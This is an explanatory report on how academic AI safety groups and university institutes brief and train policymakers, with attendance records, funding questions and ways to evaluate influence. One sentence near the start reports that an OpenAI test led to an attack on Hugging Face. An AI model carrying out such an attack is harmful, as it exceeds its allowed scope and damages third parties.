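# How academic AI safety groups engage policymakers, and how well it works

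## Academic safety groups, their audiences and the meaning of influence

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of that harm would come from people who misuse AI systems. AI alignment, the part of the field that gets the most attention from theorists, addresses the risk that a system will pursue something other than what its developers and users intended. This could happen because developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Russell (2023) writes in *Progress Report*, the yearly account of a research centre at Berkeley, that the resulting system "performs its task according to unknown principles". His group had just beaten superhuman Go programs with a strategy that no human opponent would have fallen for.

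Safety researchers seek out governments because a safety technique protects nobody if the companies that build AI systems leave it out, and a government, unlike a university, has the power to make them use it. Russell dates his centre's turn to regulation from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off a race among companies and turned a subject the centre had discussed for years as a hypothetical into an immediate concern. Demand from policymakers has grown too. Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 bills on AI that legislators in 48 US states had introduced that year. Policymakers are also responding to actual incidents. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senator demanded details of an OpenAI test that led to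 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Who does the engaging

A few university centres work only on safety or extreme risk. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, does mostly technical work, though CHAI (2022) also lists advice to governments and international organisations on subjects from autonomous weapons to the future of employment. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studies existential risks, which it defines as those that could end in human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and covers biological and environmental risks as well as AI. It runs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme with a neighbouring Cambridge centre, and the programme's stated aims include seeing its policy recommendations put into practice. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute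 closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed its faculty, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts.

Broad AI institutes, as distinct from safety groups, do much of the teaching. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) teach policymakers about AI in general, with safety as one topic among many. Only one of the fifteen numbered sessions in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had safe and robust AI as its title. Princeton SPIA's *The Princeton AI Dialogues*, the page for a series CITP runs with Princeton's public policy school, lists recent congressional briefings on AI companions and on jobs. A well-attended event at either institute is therefore evidence that policymakers will listen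 to academics about AI, but much weaker evidence that anyone has absorbed an argument about alignment.

Students also run AI safety groups. Georgia Tech describes its AI Safety Initiative as a student group that aims to steer AI research and policy. Robey's *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI* reports that the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative, a club, co-hosted a symposium for more than 150 students, researchers and policymakers. Most such events are smaller, and at some of them policymakers' offices inform a campus audience rather than the reverse. Cornell AI Alignment's *The State of State AI Policy, with Henry Josephson* records 21 people at a talk by an aide to a New York State legislator.

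Advocacy groups, which exist to get particular rules passed, are not academic and serve here only as a comparison. One example is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opened a state-level branch in September 2026 (Route Fifty, *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*, 2026). Universities tend to distinguish themselves from such groups. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, presents Princeton's meetings for state legislators as a neutral venue, separate from industry lobbyists and from advocacy groups "sounding alarms about risks".

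The line between academic and advocacy groups is not always clear. Center for AI Policy's *Policy Advocacy Network* describes how an advocacy group organised students from 25 member organisations, many of them at universities, to show AI demonstrations to elected leaders. On the academic side, CSER's submission to the UK's national research assessment credits the centre's "research and lobbying activity". *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for the centre's researchers by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, repeats the phrase without comment.

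### Formats and audiences

Event names vary between organisers, and a "workshop" at one may be much like a seminar at another, so it helps to sort events by what the audience has to do.

| Format | Who attends | Who speaks | What the audience has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | One office, or a small group of members or staff | A few experts | Listen and ask questions |
| Seminar | A small group of policymakers | An expert opens, then everyone talks | Read a case beforehand and discuss it |
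| Workshop | Some tens of legislators or officials, for a day or more | Experts, then the participants | Work through exercises, sometimes towards a joint document |
| Boot camp | Usually legislative staff, in residence for several days | A succession of lecturers | Follow a whole course |
| Public debate | Anyone, policymakers included | Speakers for opposed positions | Judge between them, sometimes by a vote |
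| Parliamentary debate | Members of the legislature | The members | Take a position on the record |
| Role-play exercise | Officials or staff who play assigned roles | Mostly the players, with a facilitator | Make decisions in an invented crisis |

Princeton's "precepts" are a clear example of the seminar. Princeton CITP planned for about 18 people from congressional offices and federal agencies, sent them case studies in advance, and spent most of the session on discussion. *Shaping the Future of AI* (Patel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in Sacramento where nearly 30 legislators from western states worked on case studies and hands-on exercises. The hosts were an association of state governments and a scientific society, not a university. Rios Rojas and colleagues set out a more diplomatic version of the workshop, which CSER used around the Biological Weapons Convention. Each participant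 speaks for five minutes, under a rule that lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the organisers turn the result into a report. Many academic workshops hardly involve policymakers. CHAI's first government-funded workshop, in October 2022, brought together 51 people to write a research agenda, mostly researchers, with some government representatives.

Parliamentary debates differ from the other formats because academics cannot speak in them, so their work comes up only if a member raises it. Role-play is the rarest format. The Center for AI Policy, again an advocacy group, ran a tabletop exercise in which directors of 911 emergency call centres practised responding to deepfakes and other AI-generated threats.

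In Washington, academic safety groups usually meet with staff. Staff read the papers, draft bills and hearing questions, and advise the member. Russell's dated list for early 2023 has five meetings with congressional offices, four with senators' staff and one with a member, Representative Bill Foster. The text of the same document says that he engaged with members of Congress "including senate majority leader Charles Schumer", but the list's only entry for Schumer is a meeting with his staff. The trial in Congress that Crowley, Scott and colleagues report in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* also surveyed office staff, most often legislative assistants.

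These staffers may get very little guidance. An analyst at a Washington think tank told Transformer that people on the Hill come to him saying the boss "wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. That makes staffers a receptive audience, but they still have to persuade the member of what they learn.

Members sometimes attend briefings themselves. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes three educational briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last classified and open to all senators. IAPP reports plans for a closed-door briefing of lawmakers with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation. In both cases the host was a senator or a group of senators. Two cases are limited evidence, but members are probably more likely to accept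 an invitation from a colleague than from a university.

### Three uses of research

Suppose the staffer does take something away. What would it mean to say that the research had influence? The standard answer comes from the sociologist Carol Weiss, and the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets it out. Research has a conceptual use when it changes how policymakers think about a problem, an instrumental use when they apply it directly to a decision, and a tactical use when they call on it to support or attack a proposal. (Weiss also had a category for cases where the law obliges officials to use evidence.)

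The idea of existential risk is a plausible AI example of conceptual use. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits the Oxford institute with the concept, and by January 2023 Russell had listed a consultation with the British Foreign Office on "AI existential risk". The label may be his rather than the ministry's. This difficulty is typical of conceptual use, because the source of an idea becomes harder to identify as the idea spreads.

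Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* lists a September 2026 report by Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan for California's Department of Technology on how to implement the state's law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. If the department adopts a recommendation because of the report, that would be instrumental use.

The closed-door briefing with Hinton and Tegmark is an example of tactical use. Its host, Senator Bernie Sanders, was by then reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, so he hardly needed the speakers to make up his mind, but they could help him make his case. A colleague who came undecided and left worried would have put the same briefing to conceptual use.

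A single event can involve several uses of evidence, and the National Research Council doubts that even the users can tell them apart. The Council also defends tactical use, which scientists tend to despise, on the grounds that once one side argues from evidence, the other side finds evidence harder to ignore.

Instrumental use, which academics most like to claim, seems rare. Conaway quotes Weiss's 1977 finding that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". The National Research Council estimates that programmes required to show evidence of their effectiveness made up less than 0.2 per cent of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. Weiss did not think the slow spread of ideas was always good either, because much of what reaches officials this way is oversimplified or wrong. She suggested calling the result "endarkenment". A safety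 group can therefore influence how a ministry talks about AI without helping the ministry understand it better.

### From attendance to effect

Universities can define policy impact broadly. The indicators in Rios Rojas and colleagues range from a new bill in Parliament to gaining new skills. A stricter approach tracks influence through a series of steps. A policymaker attends an event, learns more, changes their views, and then acts in public, for example by sponsoring a bill or voting. After that, a rule has to include the advice, and the rule has to change what AI developers do.

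In a hypothetical example, a university invites 60 congressional staffers to a morning seminar on whether AI developers should have to report serious safety incidents to the government. Twenty attend, and their average score on a ten-question quiz rises from four at the start to seven at the end. The staffers have learned something, but the higher scores don't show that they became more supportive of mandatory reporting, because a staffer who now understands how incident reporting works in aviation may decide that it could never work for software. At the end, 12 of the 20 favour mandatory reporting, but 11 of those 12 already favoured it when they arrived.

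A few weeks later, two of the members they work for co-sponsor a reporting bill, which one of them had promised to do in her last campaign. The bill becomes law with a deadline of fifteen days, a figure that came from a trade association. The seminar's speakers had argued for three. The reports go to an agency that has nobody to read them, and developers carry on as before. The organisers can still truthfully say that the room was full, that attendees' knowledge jumped, that a majority were in favour and that the bill became law.

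A speaker's advice can also reach the text of a bill without changing the mind of the staffer who heard it. A staffer who was bored by the talk might still pass the speaker's phone number to the colleague drafting the bill.

The organisers don't know what would have happened without the seminar. The member with the campaign promise would have sponsored the bill anyway. Without a university's event, policymakers would usually still hear from someone else. Transformer describes company-sponsored briefings that fill the gap where Congress lacks its own expertise, so the fair comparison may be between a staffer who attended the seminar and one who spent the morning with a company's lobbyist.

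Comparing staffers who attended the seminar with those who did not can overstate its influence because of a selection effect, in which people who already care about a subject are more likely to attend. Suppose 60 per cent of attendees favour mandatory reporting after the seminar, compared with 30 per cent (12 of 40) of those who stayed away. If 55 per cent of attendees already held that view when they arrived, 25 of the 30 percentage points between the groups existed before the seminar began.

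Randomisation deals with the problem. The university draws 30 of the 60 names by lottery and invites only those, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The comparison has to include all 30 invited staffers, even those who never came, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection. With only 30 people in each group, one group can still easily be keener than the other by chance, and small trials often miss real effects.

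### What each kind of evidence can show

Randomised trials provide the best evidence of cause, though their scope is limited. Researchers can randomly assign offices to a briefing and see what staff say or what bills members introduce, but they can hardly do the same with a whole statute. The trial by Crowley and colleagues also concerned child and family policy, not AI.

Before-and-after surveys are the next strongest evidence. They compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes the crudest selection effect. But they cannot separate the event's effect from that of the week's news, and participants who have just received their hosts' hospitality may give the answers the hosts would like. Officials' own reports of what influenced them are weaker still, if the National Research Council is right that people explain their use of research poorly. Organisers' records are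 the weakest, because they are good evidence only for the first of the six links, who was invited and who came.

Fewer kinds of evidence are available for the later stages of influence. Universities' impact claims extend to laws, but whoever makes such a claim benefits if it is accepted. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* says that CSER's work has led governments worldwide to introduce measures against such risks. Russell says that his involvement was "instrumental" in moving recommender systems, the software that picks what people see online, into the high-risk class of the EU's AI Act. He wrote that in May 2023, while negotiators were still working on the Act, and as support he mentions only "multiple calls" with members of the European Parliament and Commission negotiators, which establish contact but not influence.

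Process tracing is a better way to test such a claim. The investigator takes a single rule and works out what documents and dates to expect under each explanation of its origin. The academics have a strong case if a distinctive clause appears in their report, then in the next draft of the bill, and in nobody else's submission, but a poor one if a company's memo had the same clause a year earlier. The method can show that advice reached the text of one law, but not how often that happens, and investigators tend to pick cases where advice had some effect.

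## Workshops, seminars and boot camps: what the organisers' records show

Most of what outsiders can learn about a university's event for policymakers comes from the university itself. Stanford HAI's Congressional Boot Camp on AI is a partial exception. Stanford pays for congressional staff to fly to California each August, and House rules require the sponsor to give each House traveller a signed account of the trip's costs within ten days of their return. Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025) comes with a list of participants and a syllabus. Anyone who knowingly falsifies the form risks prosecution.

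### Stanford's boot camp

Stanford has given several dates for the start of the programme. In an earlier booklet, Stanford HAI thanks Amy Zegart, Herb Lin and Russell Wald for founding the first congressional boot camp, on cybersecurity, in 2014. Wald, now the institute's executive director, told VentureBeat in 2023 that someone on the Intelligence Committee had set the target of raising staffers' general knowledge of the subject from three to five on a scale of ten, saying that this would mean "you've done the nation a service".

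Stanford's boot camps for congressional staff began to cover AI around 2019. Stanford HAI (2023) says its boot camp began that year, with 24 attendees. This was probably the combined cybersecurity and AI event described in Stanford HAI's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford*, because the institute's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) calls the August 2022 session the first on AI alone. The institute now counts the programme's years from 2022, since *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*, its page inviting applications for 2026, says the programme is in its fifth year.

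LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, has made its own count of attendance from the participant lists in House and Senate travel disclosures.

| Year | Stanford's figure | LegiStorm's figure | Party of the staffers' offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24 | – | – |
| 2022 | 25 | 24 | 13 Democratic, 11 Republican |
| 2023 | 28 | 32 | 15 Democratic, 16 Republican |
| 2024 | – | 27 | 13 Democratic, 13 Republican |
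| 2025 | 15 from the House | – | 5 Democratic, 5 Republican, 5 committee staff |
| 2026 | 24 | – | 11 Democratic, 10 Republican, 3 committee staff |

The party figures up to 2024 come from LegiStorm. Those for 2025 and 2026 come from counting the offices on Stanford's lists, which don't give a party for staff of the ordinary committees. The 2026 total is the number of staffers with a biography in the event's booklet, so it would include anyone who cancelled late.

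The two sources disagree by one person in 2022 and by four in 2023. The smaller difference seems to be Stanford's mistake. In 2023 the institute put total attendance since the first boot camp at 76. Subtracting the 24 people who attended in 2019 and the 28 in 2023 leaves 24 for 2022, assuming there were no other boot camps. That matches LegiStorm's number, not the 25 Stanford had announced. The larger difference is harder to explain. Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* also gives 28, but a reporter would normally get that figure from the organisers. Perhaps some staffers on the filed lists did not make the trip.

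Whichever count is right, the class has stayed about the same size, while applications rose by 40 per cent in 2023, according to Wald. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of demand, because the number of places limits it. The party balance is also partly Stanford's choice. Wald told VentureBeat that the programme aims for a mix of parties and chambers. Still, the balance shows that offices in both parties are willing to send someone.

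Stanford wants permanent mid-level or senior staff and turns away congressional fellows, whom outside programmes place in offices temporarily. The 2026 participants included Will Burns, who handles AI for Representative Jay Obernolte and was working on bills for a national AI framework that would address federal preemption of state laws. Eleven of the 24 biographies in Stanford HAI's booklet mention AI. Other participants covered health, energy or defence, which fits Wald's view that AI now reaches well beyond the technology committees. Only one biography mentions alignment, that of Daniel Park, policy counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, who was already "especially interested in AI alignment and control" when he arrived.

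Some offices have sent staff more than once. Representative Eugene Vindman's office sent its chief of staff in 2025 and its legislative director in 2026, and Hakeem Jeffries's office sent someone in both 2024 and 2025. An office that sends a senior person for three days, a year after a colleague went, presumably heard that the trip was worth it. That is slightly better evidence than a quotation in a press release, because the office has to give up staff time.

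On Monday 10 August 2026, the staffers heard about human-centred design, data, chips, safety and governance, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson spoke over dinner about automation and jobs. Tuesday's sessions covered healthcare, robots, schools and the government's own use of AI, and the staffers visited Stanford's robotics centre. Late that afternoon, an investor, an investment firm's head of AI policy and a Google DeepMind executive discussed the role of business. The dinner afterwards featured Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Wednesday began at a national laboratory and went on to cover scientific discovery, energy, national security, law and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user).

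The only session on safe and robust AI lasted an hour. One of its two speakers, Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on preventing aircraft collisions. The printed description covers driverless cars, autonomous aircraft, biased inputs and decisions that are hard to explain. Those are safety problems, but the description doesn't mention systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Three speakers in other sessions might have raised that subject, though the agenda doesn't record what anyone said. Emma Brunskill, whose lab belongs to a group called AI Safety @Stanford, was on the education panel, and Yejin Choi, who lists AI safety among her interests, was on the national security panel. Rob Reich, who spoke in the governance session, had spent 2024–25 as senior adviser to the US government's AI Safety Institute.

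The 2026 agenda lacks two elements of earlier years. In 2025 Peter Norvig gave a 45-minute introduction to the basic concepts, and Stanford HAI (2025) advertised a three-hour simulation of the National Security Council in a crisis. Tech Brew reported that staffers did a similar exercise in 2023, about an imagined confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. Without a simulation, the 2026 participants mostly listened, asked questions and toured laboratories. They also had two breakfast sessions, of fifteen and thirty minutes, in which Stanford staff reviewed the key concepts of the days before.

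### Shorter events

Wald refuses to hold the boot camp in Washington because, he told VentureBeat, "life is going to intervene". For example, a staffer might miss a session because their child has a cold. Other universities accept that risk and go to where the staffers work.

Johns Hopkins expected about 50 of them at a single session in Washington in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). That is about twice the size of Stanford's class, and the session, a talk on government, national security and ethics, didn't require a flight. Attendance figures don't show whether 50 people learn more in total from one session than 25 do in three days.

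Princeton's briefings cover narrower subjects. In December 2025 it briefed House and Senate staff on AI companions, the chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Mihir Kshirsagar of the university's technology policy clinic and the researcher Rose Guingrich discussed children's online safety, existing state and federal rules, and technical safeguards. A staffer working on a bill about chatbots and children could use that briefing the same week. Princeton SPIA also announced briefings for April 2026 on whether AI replaces jobs or redesigns them, with speakers including a former chief economist of the Labor Department. Princeton also invites federal agencies' chief AI officers to working dinners, where faculty offer to help them carry out their mandates.

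In the summer of 2023, Carnegie Mellon experts briefed the AI caucuses of both chambers of Congress, staff on at least five committees, the offices of four Democratic senators, the Republican Policy Committee, the White House science office, the National Security Council, the FBI and several departments. The university's account, *CMU's Summer of AI Experts on the Hill*, doesn't record how many people attended any of these meetings or what they asked. The university wanted to give officials a "balanced assessment" amid talk of an existential threat, and its examples of legitimate threats were job losses and racial bias. A group like CSER would be unlikely to call that balanced, so academic briefings on AI can either support the safety groups' case or compete with it.

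California State Senator Jerry McNerney gave a keynote at a half-day workshop in Berkeley on 30 April 2026. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing and the Tech Policy Initiative of the CITRIS and Banatao Institute ran it together. According to the listing in Funcheap's *AI Governance Workshop* (2026), the organisers wanted to know how research findings could reach policymakers more easily and which kinds of regulation could keep up with the technology. Registration was free and open to anyone, and students presented their work in the morning. Researchers probably learned more about legislators that afternoon than the other way round, which is useful if they plan to write for legislators later.

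### Events about safety

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, ran the event with the most direct message about catastrophic risk. On 24 February 2025 it brought research teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building to demonstrate what current systems could do. Visitors tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misreported where drones had gone. The group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) mentions many congressional staffers but doesn't say how many, and names only one member of Congress, Bill Foster. Foster is also the only member on Russell's list of meetings from early 2023, so he may have been persuaded of the risks before the exhibition.

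The organisers said they were confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation. The researchers may not have shared that aim. One presenter's page, *U.S. Capitol — AI Congressional Demo Speaker*, describes the day as a demonstration of research, including work on safety and explainability. The arrangement suits both sides, since the advocates can book space in Congress and the academics have research to show there. But congressional staff may not notice the difference between the research and the campaign.

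Researchers from safety groups also speak at conferences that others organise. At the event covered in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative spoke about ways to verify what AI developers are doing. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, ran the second edition with three think tanks in Washington in March 2026. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) puts attendance at more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists, but gives no separate figure for policymakers, the only group that matters here.

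In June 2025, the joint network of Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, and Umeå University in Sweden launched a roadmap for research on AI policy in a 75-minute public session. The summary in Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the aim as governance that rests on evidence and serves society's needs more than purely economic interests, which is a much broader aim than safety.

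In CSER's guide to planning this sort of work, by Rios Rojas and colleagues, an event is usually one step in a longer process. The workshop on the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, was the fourth of six steps. The researchers first looked for a weak point in the treaty negotiations. Then they asked someone who knew the process what was realistic, and talked with the people involved until there was some trust. After the workshop, they wrote up the results in different versions for different readers and submitted the report to the UN.

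The centre submitted evidence on AI to the House of Lords in response to an open call. Its researchers drafted the paper in a shared online document, put the evidence in bullet points, and drew a diagram of how the topics were related. When the Lords sent further questions, the team gave each one to the researcher who knew the subject, and got the co-authors' agreement before replying. Advising the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, was more formal. For that, the guide recommends sticking to a script and working with an outside organisation that can make introductions and train the researchers.

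The guide's advice on setting up an all-party parliamentary group, an informal body of MPs and peers with a shared interest, resembles what a lobbying firm might offer. It recommends that researchers keep a database of parliamentarians with notes on what each one cares about, adapt a standard message accordingly, and send cold emails or attend the sessions MPs hold for constituents. It also recommends tracking how many policies they have affected and how many people they have engaged. The number of people engaged is easy to collect, but counting the policies affected requires an idea of what would have happened without the researchers, which the guide's steps don't provide.

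Stanford teaches a whole curriculum to people who may not need it soon, whereas CSER tends to start from a decision that somebody is already making and then identify who can influence it. CSER's method reaches fewer people, but it produces submissions and reports that an investigator can later compare with the outcome.

However, the guide draws on a narrow group of people and is mostly researchers' advice about what works on officials. Its case studies come from interviews with six of the centre's own experts and one go-between who connects scientists with policymakers. Later parts add a survey of nine of the centre's experts, a focus group of 26 and a single policymaker. The guide also predates the current interest in AI. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, the later book chapter by Rios-Rojas, Richards and colleagues, is based on a report from July 2021, more than a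 year before ChatGPT. Cold emails may matter less now that senators organise briefings themselves.

### Who pays and who speaks

Critics of sponsored travel argue that whoever pays for a trip, or speaks on it, shapes what staffers learn from it. Much of their evidence concerns industry-funded trips. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and others that were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) describes visits to AI companies in San Francisco, New York, Los Angeles and London. The group that paid for those visits includes many lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

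Such trips have quickly become common. LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024) counts 24 trips in 2022 that listed AI as a purpose, about 80 in 2023, and 89 by July 2024. The 2022 figure equals LegiStorm's headcount for the 2022 boot camp, so if LegiStorm counts each traveller as a trip, Stanford may have hosted almost all of that year's trips. The costs are consistent with that way of counting. Spending in 2023 averaged less than $1,900 a trip, close to the $1,702 that Stanford's 2025 filing lists for one House staffer, Alan McQuinn, for flights, three nights' lodging, meals and ground transport. By 2024 the average had reached about $5,600.

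Sludge's *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (2025) makes the more general complaint that the agendas of sponsored trips typically lack watchdog organisations to provide balance. How far does this complaint apply to Stanford?

Stanford has a fair answer to questions about money, though part of it is poorly documented. The House filing names Stanford University as the only sponsor, and Wald signed to certify that the expenses were actual costs. The filing doesn't show where the university got the money. Best of AI's *Stanford University Just Schooled Congress on AI*, a website's summary of a press report, says that the main funder was the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, and that Wald's division takes no corporate money. The speakers it mentions suggest that it describes the 2023 boot camp. A second-hand summary is weak evidence for a claim this important,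 and even if accurate it wouldn't cover later years. The claim about corporate money also covers only Wald's division, which is one part of the institute. According to her biography in the 2026 booklet, Vanessa Parli, one of the institute's managing directors, manages its research partnerships with industry. She also moderated the session on the role of business.

Stanford also says that it follows congressional ethics rules. There is no reason to doubt this, but the form that House rules require covers who paid, how much, and for whom, not who gets to speak.

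Four of the 39 people who gave talks or sat on panels in 2026 (leaving out the moderators and the welcome) came from companies or investment firms, but they had prominent slots. The investor Sarah Guo, the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz and Google DeepMind's representative sat on the business panel with no outside critic, and Huang then spoke at the main dinner. OpenAI's chief financial officer had featured at the equivalent dinner a year earlier. Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz therefore reached congressional staff through a university in the same year that, according to Shaw and Moore, industry groups with ties to them were paying for trips. Others on the programme hold company roles as well as Stanford posts. John Hennessy, who spoke on the last evening, chairs the board of Google's parent company, and Li runs her own AI company.

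*Working the Refs*, a report by the Washington watchdog Tech Transparency Project, looked at 15 academics who attended an AI roundtable held by Representative Ro Khanna. It found that all of them had worked or consulted for big technology companies, received research money from the industry, or had links to organisations that had. The last criterion is so broad that it would cover most people at a large American university, and the watchdog acknowledges that many of the 15 are respected experts and that some have criticised the industry. Its stronger complaint is that nobody disclosed the ties. Stanford does better on disclosure because its booklet lists many of these affiliations, though staffers may not read that far. Safety groups have company contacts too. CSER's guide lists OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft among the organisations the centre has worked with.

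Wald's own defence is that companies want products they can sell, while universities teach and draw on many disciplines to do it. He also said that the boot camp does not tell people what to do. The agenda supports the first claim reasonably well, since professors of law, medicine and education far outnumber executives. The second needs qualifying, because universities also want things from Congress. Staffers read in the 2026 booklet's welcome note that American leadership in AI "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem", and two of them worked for the committees that decide federal spending. In the summer of their briefings, Carnegie Mellon's deans proposed a federally funded rapid response team for AI, modelled on a cybersecurity team that the government had set up at the university in the 1980s. Neither request is improper, and more public research on AI may be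 a good idea, but universities have a stake in research funding much as Nvidia has one in chips.

### From headcounts to outcomes

The lists show that universities can meet with staff from both parties who write AI policy, year after year. An agenda shows what those staffers had the chance to hear. If it has no session on alignment, the boot camp is an unlikely source of a staffer's sudden interest in the subject.

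Organisers can easily collect satisfaction ratings, but the results are hard to interpret. A lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee who took part in 2023 told Stanford that he left with "a more nuanced understanding of AI's potential and risks". That is a claim of conceptual use, and it may well be true, but Stanford chose the quotation for its own news page. Guests also tend to be kind on feedback forms. Even an honest top score would show only that participants enjoyed the course, and they might still forget most of it soon afterwards.

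The careers of past participants are no better as evidence, because a programme that picks ambitious mid-level and senior staffers will produce some impressive alumni whatever it teaches them. Wald said in 2023 that someone from the first AI boot camp had since joined President Biden's cabinet. VentureBeat presumed that he meant Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative.

The accounts that Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon give of these events contain no outcome evaluation, neither a before-and-after comparison of what staffers knew nor any follow-up on what they did with the knowledge. The remark that started the Stanford programme suggests a way to test what participants learn. The organisers could give them ten questions on the flight out and ten similar ones on the last afternoon, and see whether scores of three had risen to five.

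The organisers could go further with little extra effort. Applications to Stanford grew much faster than places in 2023, so it presumably turns suitable people away. It could choose the final participants from the suitable applicants by lottery, with a separate draw for each party to keep the balance. Six months later, it could send a short questionnaire to those who attended and those who missed out, and compare their answers. With about 25 places a year, the organisers would need to pool several years of results to learn much from the comparison.

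## The routes from a university into government

A boot camp gives staffers a general education, but its organisers can't see how staffers later use it. Researchers can also reach government more directly by answering a committee's questions in writing or in person, briefing members privately, writing a report that governments have commissioned, or joining the staff for a year. The most important factors in judging influence are who picks the expert and what an outsider can check afterwards.

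| Route | Who picks the expert | What the expert produces | When it arrives | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | Nobody; anyone can respond | A paper answering the committee's questions | While the committee is investigating | Usually the full text |
| Oral testimony | The committee, often by party | A statement and answers | During an inquiry, or just before members amend a bill | A transcript or recording |
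| Closed briefing | The member who convenes it | A talk and private answers | Whenever the convener likes | What participants tell reporters |
| Commissioned report | Governments and the scientist who leads the work | A long review of the research | On a fixed timetable, usually before any particular rule | The report and its authors' names |
| Fellowship or secondment | A fellowship programme and the office | Analysis, advice and draft bills | From the first idea onwards | The bill, under the member's name |

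### Written evidence

A House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks published a list of questions, and CSER answered about half a dozen of them. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, begins by reporting that key works define a global catastrophe as the loss of a tenth of humanity or, on lower thresholds, more than 10 million deaths. It then argues against studying hazards one at a time, because a hazard such as a major earthquake only becomes a risk if people have built infrastructure that it can bring down.

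AI takes up a small part of the paper. CSER's researchers wanted the UK to take an early lead on arms control for military AI, especially where it involves nuclear weapons, and to invest in regulation and auditing to hold developers of new technologies accountable. They also told the committee that the last section, on governance, went beyond its request.

A group can submit written evidence without an invitation, but so can everyone else, and the published text doesn't show whether any peer on the committee read it. An investigator can still use the text to compare CSER's requests with the committee's recommendations. If the committee recommended regular "horizon-scanning", an organised search for new threats, that would be weak evidence of CSER's influence, because other respondents probably asked for it too. A recommendation for arms control covering AI in nuclear forces would be better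 evidence.

Even then, the idea might have arrived by a route other than the submission. Avin and colleagues cite an earlier publication that drew on "in-depth discussions with UK government departments", so officials may have heard some of the advice long before the Lords asked for it.

### Testimony and closed briefings

Witnesses must be invited to give oral testimony. A typical US congressional committee hearing has about three witnesses, according to *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025), the slides of a talk by a computer scientist who had worked in a senator's office. At one such hearing in July 2023, Stuart Russell and the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

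In September 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee debated whether federal law should override state rules on AI. *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas among the Republicans' witnesses, all of whom argued that federal law should override state rules. The chairman described the hearing as "perhaps the last" before the committee met to amend legislation. A party that calls a professor at that stage is probably using the testimony tactically, even if it is sincere.

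Testimony leaves a good record. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, appeared before a Canadian Senate committee studying AI, the Senate published a transcript. It begins with the senators introducing themselves, so readers can check who heard him as well as what he said.

Hinton and other experts briefed senators and representatives in Washington on 16 September 2026, at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying NBC News, reports that nobody kept minutes or testified under oath, so the public knows only what participants told journalists afterwards. Hinton told them that Congress had perhaps a year to put safeguards in place.

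A week before the event, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Sanders had billed it as bipartisan. Only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, came. The low Republican turnout matters more to the chances of a law than the speakers' distinction does, because a bill would need votes from some of the Republicans who stayed away.

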